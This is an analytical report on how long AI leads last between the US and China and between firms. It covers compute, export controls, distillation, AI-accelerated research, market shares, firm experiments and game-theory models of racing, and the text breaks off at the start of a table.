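A follower that steals a training recipe, meaning the methods and settings used to produce a model, still has to train the model itself. This takes time and compute, but the follower may be able to use the same methods for every later model.

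The recipe is probably also easier to steal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if a company soon trained an AI that could replace its human researchers, China would probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe even the weights. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. They are judging how well companies could protect a future model, which is little evidence of how much theft has contributed to the catch-up so far.

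### The falling cost of matching a past result

Even without stealing anything, a follower can wait for the leader's latest result to become cheap. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that prices may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another.

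These are mostly prices for *using* a model. A follower also has to train one, and the cost of that probably falls more slowly. The rates that Gundlach and colleagues used for better chips and algorithms imply a fall of about fourfold a year. If a follower can spend only a fixed fraction of what the leader's training run cost, and it learns the better methods as they appear, it has to wait this long to match the result:

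wait in years = log(leader's cost ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

| Follower's budget | Wait if costs fall 4-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's cost | 6 months | 3 months |
| A fifth | 14 months | 7.5 months |
| A twenty-fifth | 28 months | 15 months |

At the fourfold rate, a follower with a third to a half of the leader's budget should lag by six to nine months. Chinese chip production is a much smaller fraction of American production than that. So either the best Chinese developers' training runs are closer in size to American ones than chip production suggests, or these developers are getting a lot of help from distillation and other shortcuts. The first explanation is quite possible, because the size of a training run depends on how many chips one developer can gather for it, and American companies use many of their chips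 to serve customers.

The same fall in costs makes older capabilities available to almost anyone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models or offered something else customers want.

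### Compute and the American export controls

Compute is the clearest American advantage. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best 2026 chip is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300 and half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Multiplying the gap in chip numbers by the gap with the B300, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

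The largest data centres differ by a similar amount. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from the size and number of the cooling units, and worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the Huawei site's computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

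These comparisons overstate the shortage that Chinese developers face, because the developers can also use foreign chips, and some rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If all of Huawei's chips performed like its 2026 flagship, its 2026 output would equal only about 750,000 H100s.

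Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The restrictions on tools may matter more in the long run. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers, which Chan considers the main near-term bottleneck. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

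It is harder to say how much of the compute gap comes from the export controls, because Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American data-centre companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, a much younger company, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion and more than twice Alibaba's. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably still buy far fewer chips than American ones, though they might find it easier to raise money if they could buy more good chips.

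The controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chan argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Somala and Bye nevertheless expect Huawei to be about four years behind until 2030. Huawei plans to catch up partly by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030, while Nvidia's is reportedly due in 2028. Both views can be right, because China can depend much less on American chips even if its own stay just as far behind.

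Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by wiring more of them together. This uses more electricity for the same work, but China is adding power stations quickly. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's power supply could help narrow the AI gap. It would help most if American data centres ran short of power. At present China is short of chips, which extra electricity can't replace.

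### Who gains from more efficient methods

Chinese laboratories put a lot of effort into efficiency because they have to. Many of their models use only a small part of the network for each word, and some store numbers with fewer digits to save memory. These methods do not necessarily make compute less important.

The leader can also use methods that make computing more efficient. Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and someone discovers a method that makes each unit do twice as much. The developers now have the equivalent of 200 and 20. The smaller one can do things it couldn't do before, but it still has a tenth as much as the larger one, which can use the same method to train a bigger model. American companies are adopting some of the same methods. Chan says American laboratories and chipmakers are working together on storing numbers with fewer digits.

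The catch-up equation omits what a leader learns from followers, which could be substantial in AI. Chinese developers publish their methods in detail, so American developers can copy them immediately, while American discoveries reach China more slowly. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more, for example by making it easier to train on thousands of weak chips. A method that works only on very large models would widen the gap.

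A more efficient method that helps the leader and the follower equally still lets the follower reach additional fixed levels of capability, so it can spread dangerous capabilities quickly without changing who is ahead.

### Secrecy on both sides

American laboratories protect their leads by keeping their methods secret. They sometimes also hold back their strongest models, which prevents competitors from distilling them.

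METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, gives an unusually direct example of this secrecy. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR, Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that a few facts about its methods would help its competitors, which is some evidence that know-how, and not just compute, keeps the gap open.

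China has also begun to protect its technology. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that install restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or app. It also exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases.

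With that exemption, the rules would leave open the main route by which Chinese methods reach American laboratories. If China later closed that route, the American companies would lose a free source of ideas, and the gap could narrow slightly even though China had learned nothing new. But Chinese laboratories might lose more if they could no longer build on one another's published work.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

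A lead could grow if AI sped up the leader's research and followers couldn't get the same benefit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises what OpenAI published on November 18. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

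The rise shows that agents have become much more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but not that research is twice as fast. Researchers choose what to hand over, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices may account for part of the improvement. Even if agents did 46% of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would finish only about 1.9 times as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. In practice the gain would be smaller because people still have to check the work, though it could be larger if agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

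According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A follower with an equally good model but few chips couldn't give its researchers nearly as much help. This is one way a lead in compute could speed up research, even if every method leaked.

METR tried to measure the speed-up itself, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out from this that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about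 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is close to the result of adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1.

The estimate of 1.7 is therefore not independent evidence, and it depends on METR's guess about the cause. METR based that guess largely on material that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers, but METR suggests it could also be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

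The pace of progress can also double without AI doing the research. Progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in pace in 2024, at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. Chinese developers soon learned to build such models too, and their lag did not grow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025.

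If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which researchers don't control, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

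speed of research = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, making research three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, a very uncertain figure, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. By the same formula, a follower with a quarter of the leader's experiment compute would need four times the leader's labour to keep up, so compute would still matter even if AI researchers were widely available.

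Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark gains are a good guide to real research. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from inside Google. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as real work, but a weaker objection to METR's main result, which is about how fast benchmark scores are rising. METR warns that this trend may not carry over to less clearly defined work, and reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

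None of these studies compares a leader with a follower, so they can't show whether AI research is widening leads. The lag in months is a poor guide to this. Suppose a leader doubles its pace for a year while a follower seven months behind doesn't speed up. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the follower 12, so the gap grows from 7 months' worth to 19. But the leader now covers that distance in nine and a half months, so the calendar lag has grown by only two and a half months. Benchmark comparisons could easily miss that increase, even though the capability gap has nearly tripled.

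The latest comparisons don't show even that small increase. They put Kimi K3.1 Pro only three to five months behind, though they probably understate the gap a little because they date from soon after the model's release and leave out unreleased American models. Still, it would be hard for a follower to get that close without speeding up as well. Chinese developers may be getting some of the same help from AI, from their own models or from American ones that anyone can pay to use.

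## Market data and field experiments on leads between firms

A company can have the best AI model for months and earn little from it, or fall behind technically and keep its customers. Market data show how closely technical and commercial leads have moved together among AI developers. Researchers have also begun to test, through field experiments, whether AI widens or narrows the gap between the strongest firms that use it and the rest.

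### How long a model stays on top

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

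Companies hold first place for much longer than models do. By Epoch AI's scores, an OpenAI model was first or tied for first among publicly available models from April 2025 to mid-June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. OpenAI replaced its own leading model five times in that period. Many of the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it is safer to say that OpenAI was rarely clearly behind. Still, the seven-week median for models mostly reflects how often companies release them.

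Rankings based on users' votes are easier to influence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good but chance moved their ratings up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That is half the difference between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 comparison.

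### Which company businesses pay

Commercial positions have changed less often than the rankings, but by large amounts. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the connections through which their software uses a model. The 2023 figures come from the firm's previous edition:

| Share of business API spending | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
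| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so its figures call for caution, but payment records from Ramp, a company that handles businesses' card spending and bills, show a similar reversal. In January 2026, 35.9% of Ramp's business customers paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic (Kharazian, 2026, *Anthropic's breakout month*). Anthropic moved ahead in April, and by October it led by 44.8% to 40.6% (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

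When Anthropic moved ahead, OpenAI still had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) links Anthropic's rise to its coding tool, Claude Code. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so programmers' preference may be worth more to a firm than a higher score on a general index.

OpenAI did not lose many customers as Anthropic grew. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers quadrupled in the year to April while OpenAI's grew by 0.3%. Many businesses added a second supplier. In January 2026, 16% of Ramp's customers paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier.

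Ramp counts how many firms pay each AI company, not how much they pay. It also undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini with the office software they already buy, as Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* explains.

Anthropic also leads in revenue, with about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 compared with $10 billion for OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). But Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

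Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If the same was true in the third quarter, the cloud companies would have to keep more than 80% of that money to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's level. Accounting therefore probably doesn't explain the whole revenue gap, although counting OpenAI's partner sales in full would narrow it.

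OpenAI remains ahead with the general public. It had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion *monthly* users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only about one weekly count in four. OpenAI's monthly total must therefore be at least 1.2 billion and is probably much higher. Its weekly total was just over 800 million in late 2025, so both companies' audiences grew by roughly half in about a year. OpenAI kept its lead, but Google did not fall proportionally further behind.

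### Why customers stay after a technical lead has gone

Anthropic may have lost ground technically in its third quarter while keeping its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that its models had become less attractive relative to its rivals' during those months, yet its revenue grew by 45%.

A company's growth is weak evidence that its customers are loyal, because the whole market was growing so fast. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. In a market that doubles, a company whose share falls from 50% to 40% still grows by 60%. Anthropic's revenue rose in the third quarter, but revenue at OpenAI, its main rival, grew slightly faster.

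Customers still have good reasons to stay. A business that uses a model in its software has tested it, written instructions that suit it, and got its lawyers and security staff to approve the supplier. Switching means repeating much of this work. If the rival's model is only slightly better and will be overtaken in seven weeks, waiting may be cheaper. Many tasks, such as sorting customers' emails, also require only a fixed level of ability, which the old model already has.

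PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that switching costs last. It argues that some companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they would keep it even if a rival released a better model.

Anthropic's customers may not be locked in. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has also been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years, which it would have little need to do if they were already locked in.

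A few customers could also shift market shares quickly. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These businesses are mostly technology and finance companies with skilled engineers, so they can probably switch providers more easily than most.

Switching costs seem to protect AI companies for months, and perhaps for a few years. The market is too young to show an advantage like that of the consumer brands in Huff and Robinson's study, which lasted more than two decades. Google's share of API spending fell 12 points in one year, which suggests that a company can lose its position quickly.

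### Competition from cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models put pressure on all the leading companies. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models account for 19% of business use of models, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same use, a unit of work costs less than a fifth as much on an open model as on a closed one.

Many of the best open models are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use them. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They consider the trend a security risk,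 warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Payment data suggest such use is real but still limited. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looks at firms that pay for platforms offering many models, including open and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. These platform users spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the median business, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to be adding cheap models for some tasks and keeping expensive ones for the rest.

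Ramp's measure misses companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. It also misses those that buy a product with a Chinese model inside, as some of Cursor's customers may do without knowing it. The true share is therefore probably higher.

Even a competitor with few customers can force the leaders to charge less. In the summer, Ramp saw no sign of the broad price cuts that would suggest the American companies were losing business. By October, the average price its customers paid per million tokens (the pieces of words by which AI companies bill) had fallen 21% in a single month. Competition between the American companies may explain much of that drop. The best models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%, so customers were not abandoning them.

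Companies that copy a leader may also be paying it. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. That would be roughly $2 billion, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lost its position far more completely. In 2023, investors valued the company, which let people talk to invented characters, at $1 billion. It announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

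Character.AI gave up its technical lead in 2024, when Google hired its founders and part of its research team and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to its technology. Character.AI then relied more on models that other companies had built, so rivals could offer most of what it did. In late 2025, after families had sued the company over the deaths of users who were minors, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and lost some of its keenest users.

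The $1 billion figure was for a whole company, including some of the world's best AI researchers, while the $32 million was for a website and app without them, so the difference is a misleading measure of how much the company's lead shrank. Google's payment had also bought out the early investors at well above the 2023 valuation. Most of the value was in the founders' tacit knowledge, which left with them. The lawsuits damaged what remained, though nobody can say whether the company would have survived if it hadn't been sued.

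### Experiments on workers

The best-known evidence on who gains from using AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore.

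Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The system had learned from past conversations, including what the best agents did differently, so it passed on some of their tacit knowledge.

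In some jobs, experts have lost time by using AI. In the first half of 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers, who worked on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. But by February 2026, METR thought that AI was probably speeding such programmers up, though it couldn't measure the effect reliably because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI.

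These results show differences between workers shrinking, but differences between firms don't necessarily shrink too. Suppose two companies each have equal numbers of experienced agents, who resolve three problems an hour, and novices, who resolve two. Both companies average 2.5. If one adopts an assistant that makes its novices 30% faster, its average rises to 2.8. Its workers are now closer in speed, but the company is 12% ahead of a rival it used to match.

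If both companies adopt the assistant, which one gains more depends on whose conversations the system learns from. A company with outstanding agents can give its system better examples, so its novices may improve more. But if both companies buy the same system, trained on conversations from across the industry, the weaker company may gain more. An experiment inside one company can't distinguish between these possibilities.

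### Experiments on firms

A few researchers have given AI to businesses instead of employees. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen half received an AI adviser that used GPT-4 and answered questions on WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide.

On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the experiment improved by just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If a business in the first group had earned twice as much as one in the second, these effects would raise the ratio to 2.5. The struggling owners asked for advice as willingly as the others did, so unequal use doesn't explain the difference. Owners probably need good judgement to tell which suggestions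 suit their business.

Two newer experiments had more mixed results. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked with a large online retail platform that added AI to seven parts of its service and randomly chose which users would encounter it. Sales increases ranged from zero to 16.3%, depending on how the AI was used, and smaller and newer sellers gained disproportionately.

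Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 young, fast-growing companies and showed half of them examples of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These companies found 44% more uses for AI and ended up with 1.9 times the revenue of the others. A few very successful start-ups can greatly change average revenue, so the exact figure may not hold up.

Who had to decide how to use the AI may explain why the experiments' results differ. The retail platform made that decision for its sellers, and the support software suggested replies to specific problems. In both cases the weaker participants gained most. The Kenyan owners had to choose their own questions and judge the answers, and the stronger owners gained. The start-up experiment suggests that knowing where to use AI is an advantage, but that followers can learn this from a few good examples.

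This is a guess based on a handful of studies. The Kenyan owners used a model from 2023, and a newer one might give struggling businesses better advice or steer them away from bad ideas more often. All the experiments were also too short to show whether the businesses that gained would keep their advantage once competitors copied them.

### Which firms use AI and profit from it

If stronger firms adopt AI sooner, differences between firms could grow even if AI helps every user equally. Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely because they cover different groups of firms, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The corporate card provider Ramp recorded AI payments by 55.9% of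 its customers in September 2026, but its customers aren't typical firms either.

The US Census Bureau surveys a much more representative group, mostly small businesses. About a quarter of American businesses used AI by late 2026, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year and that these firms employed 32% of workers. They were therefore about twice as large, on average, as firms that didn't use AI.

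*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries and found that AI use was more common among productive firms and among young firms. Greater use by productive firms would add to the productivity gap between firms, which has been widening since about 2000, while greater use by young firms could help challengers.

Firms differ even more in how much AI they use than in whether they use it. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spend a median of $10,200 per employee on AI each month, while the median firm spends $16.32, about 600 times less. Some of this gap comes from the firms' different lines of work, since a software company has far more work to give AI than a restaurant. But a follower that buys a few chatbot subscriptions is clearly not using AI the way the heaviest users do.

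So far, few firms report large benefits. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before, even though most of them used AI. AI can also make firms more efficient without raising their profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tools, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving their relative positions unchanged.

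## Game theory and crisis exercises on racing and restraint

A lead that earns a company little may still alarm a rival government, which worries about what the leader could do to it. If two powers each fear being left behind, both may rush AI development and skip safety work they would rather do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens. Whether it does depends heavily on how long a lead would last.

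### How the length of a lead changes the game

Suppose two powers each decide once whether to race or restrain themselves. If only one races, it leads for D months, and each month adds 1 to its payoff and subtracts 1 from the other power's. If both race, neither leads. Racing also makes a shared disaster more likely, which lowers each side's expected payoff by 10 if one power races and by 14 if both do.

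Each power then faces these results:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −D − 10 |
| **Race** | D − 10 | −14 |

If the rival restrains itself, racing pays only when D is more than 10. If the rival races, restraint costs D + 10 and racing costs 14, so racing is better whenever D is more than 4. Three examples show what follows:

| Length of lead | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Outcome |
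|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Restrain (0, not −7) | Restrain (−13, not −14) | Both restrain |
| 7 months | Restrain (0, not −3) | Race (−14, not −17) | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 12 months | Race (2, not 0) | Race (−14, not −22) | Both race |

Below four months, a lead is worth so little that each power should restrain itself even if the other races. Between four and ten months, each power does best by matching the other, whether that means racing or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Above ten months, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each power does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and lose 14, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

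In the stag hunt, a power should race if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above (10 − D)/6, where D is the lead in months. This threshold falls from 83% for a five-month lead to 17% for a nine-month lead, where a mild suspicion could start a race that neither side wants. An agreement in a stag hunt mainly has to reassure both sides, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to catch or punish cheats, because each side would gain by cheating even if it fully trusted the other.

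The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the prisoner's dilemma, often used to describe the AI race, fits a nuclear arms race but not AI. In the worked example, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or not, depending on the value of D.

The thresholds come from invented numbers, so it means nothing that the actual Chinese lag of six to nine months falls mostly between them. If the losses from a disaster were twice as large, the thresholds would be 8 and 20 months. If each extra month of lead were worth more than the last, with the first worth 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, a four-month lead would be worth 10 and the upper threshold would fall to four months. People who expect a decisive economic advantage therefore tend to see a prisoner's dilemma where others see a stag hunt.

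Which game the powers are playing depends only on how they rank the outcomes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this point when they set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, before arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter when a power is unsure what its rival will do.

### RAND's models of the race

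Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division between a dilemma and a stag hunt. Their RAND model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of getting AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c in added risk. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

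(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second) > c

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. That gain is worth 12, which is 20% of the 60-point difference between first and second. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 15, they face what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable.

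The length of a lead affects how much more it is worth to be first than second. If the second country could soon build an equally good system, being first would be worth only slightly more, and caution would be easier to sustain. The model leaves out the length of the lead because it assumes that only one country ever develops AGI and the other just gets to use it. Anyone applying the model has to decide separately how much a lead of a given length is worth.

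Abraham and colleagues also assume that a single racer creates all the risk. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is already racing does not make disaster more likely by racing too, so it always should. In the worked example, this would lower the first threshold from four months to zero, and any lead, however short, would be worth racing for once a rival is racing.

If instead the first racer added 4 to the risk and the second added 10, then for leads of four to ten months each power would want to race only if the other didn't. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't back down. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but that judgement depends partly on assuming that one racer brings all the risk, which they list among the model's limitations.

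They then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance each round that AGI arrives, while both earn money from ordinary AI until it does. In the example above, where c is 10, accelerating alone offers a net gain of 2 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, joint caution holds when it earns a country at least 0.22 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 2. Either condition may be hard to meet, because a country that accelerates would normally expect better products sooner.

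Cooperation is easier if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other accelerates. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as joint caution benefits each country more per round than joint acceleration. But a country can carry out the threat only if it can tell whether its rival has accelerated.

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also written for RAND, gives both countries a more aggressive option, sabotage. In his first game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear once he includes dangers that build up over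 time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

Repeated interaction helps cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes competition worse in Root's. Great powers have to deal with each other for decades, but whether they learn to cooperate therefore also depends on what each can do to the other in the meantime.

### Head starts, secrecy and safety

So far, the prospect of gaining a longer lead has made racing more tempting. A lead that a country already has can instead reduce that temptation, because it gives the country time to be careful.

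*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

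When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the maximum, the chance of disaster is 70%, because a more careful leader would lose to a rival that took no precautions. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, because the rival would rather let the leader win fairly safely than win dangerously itself.

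Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
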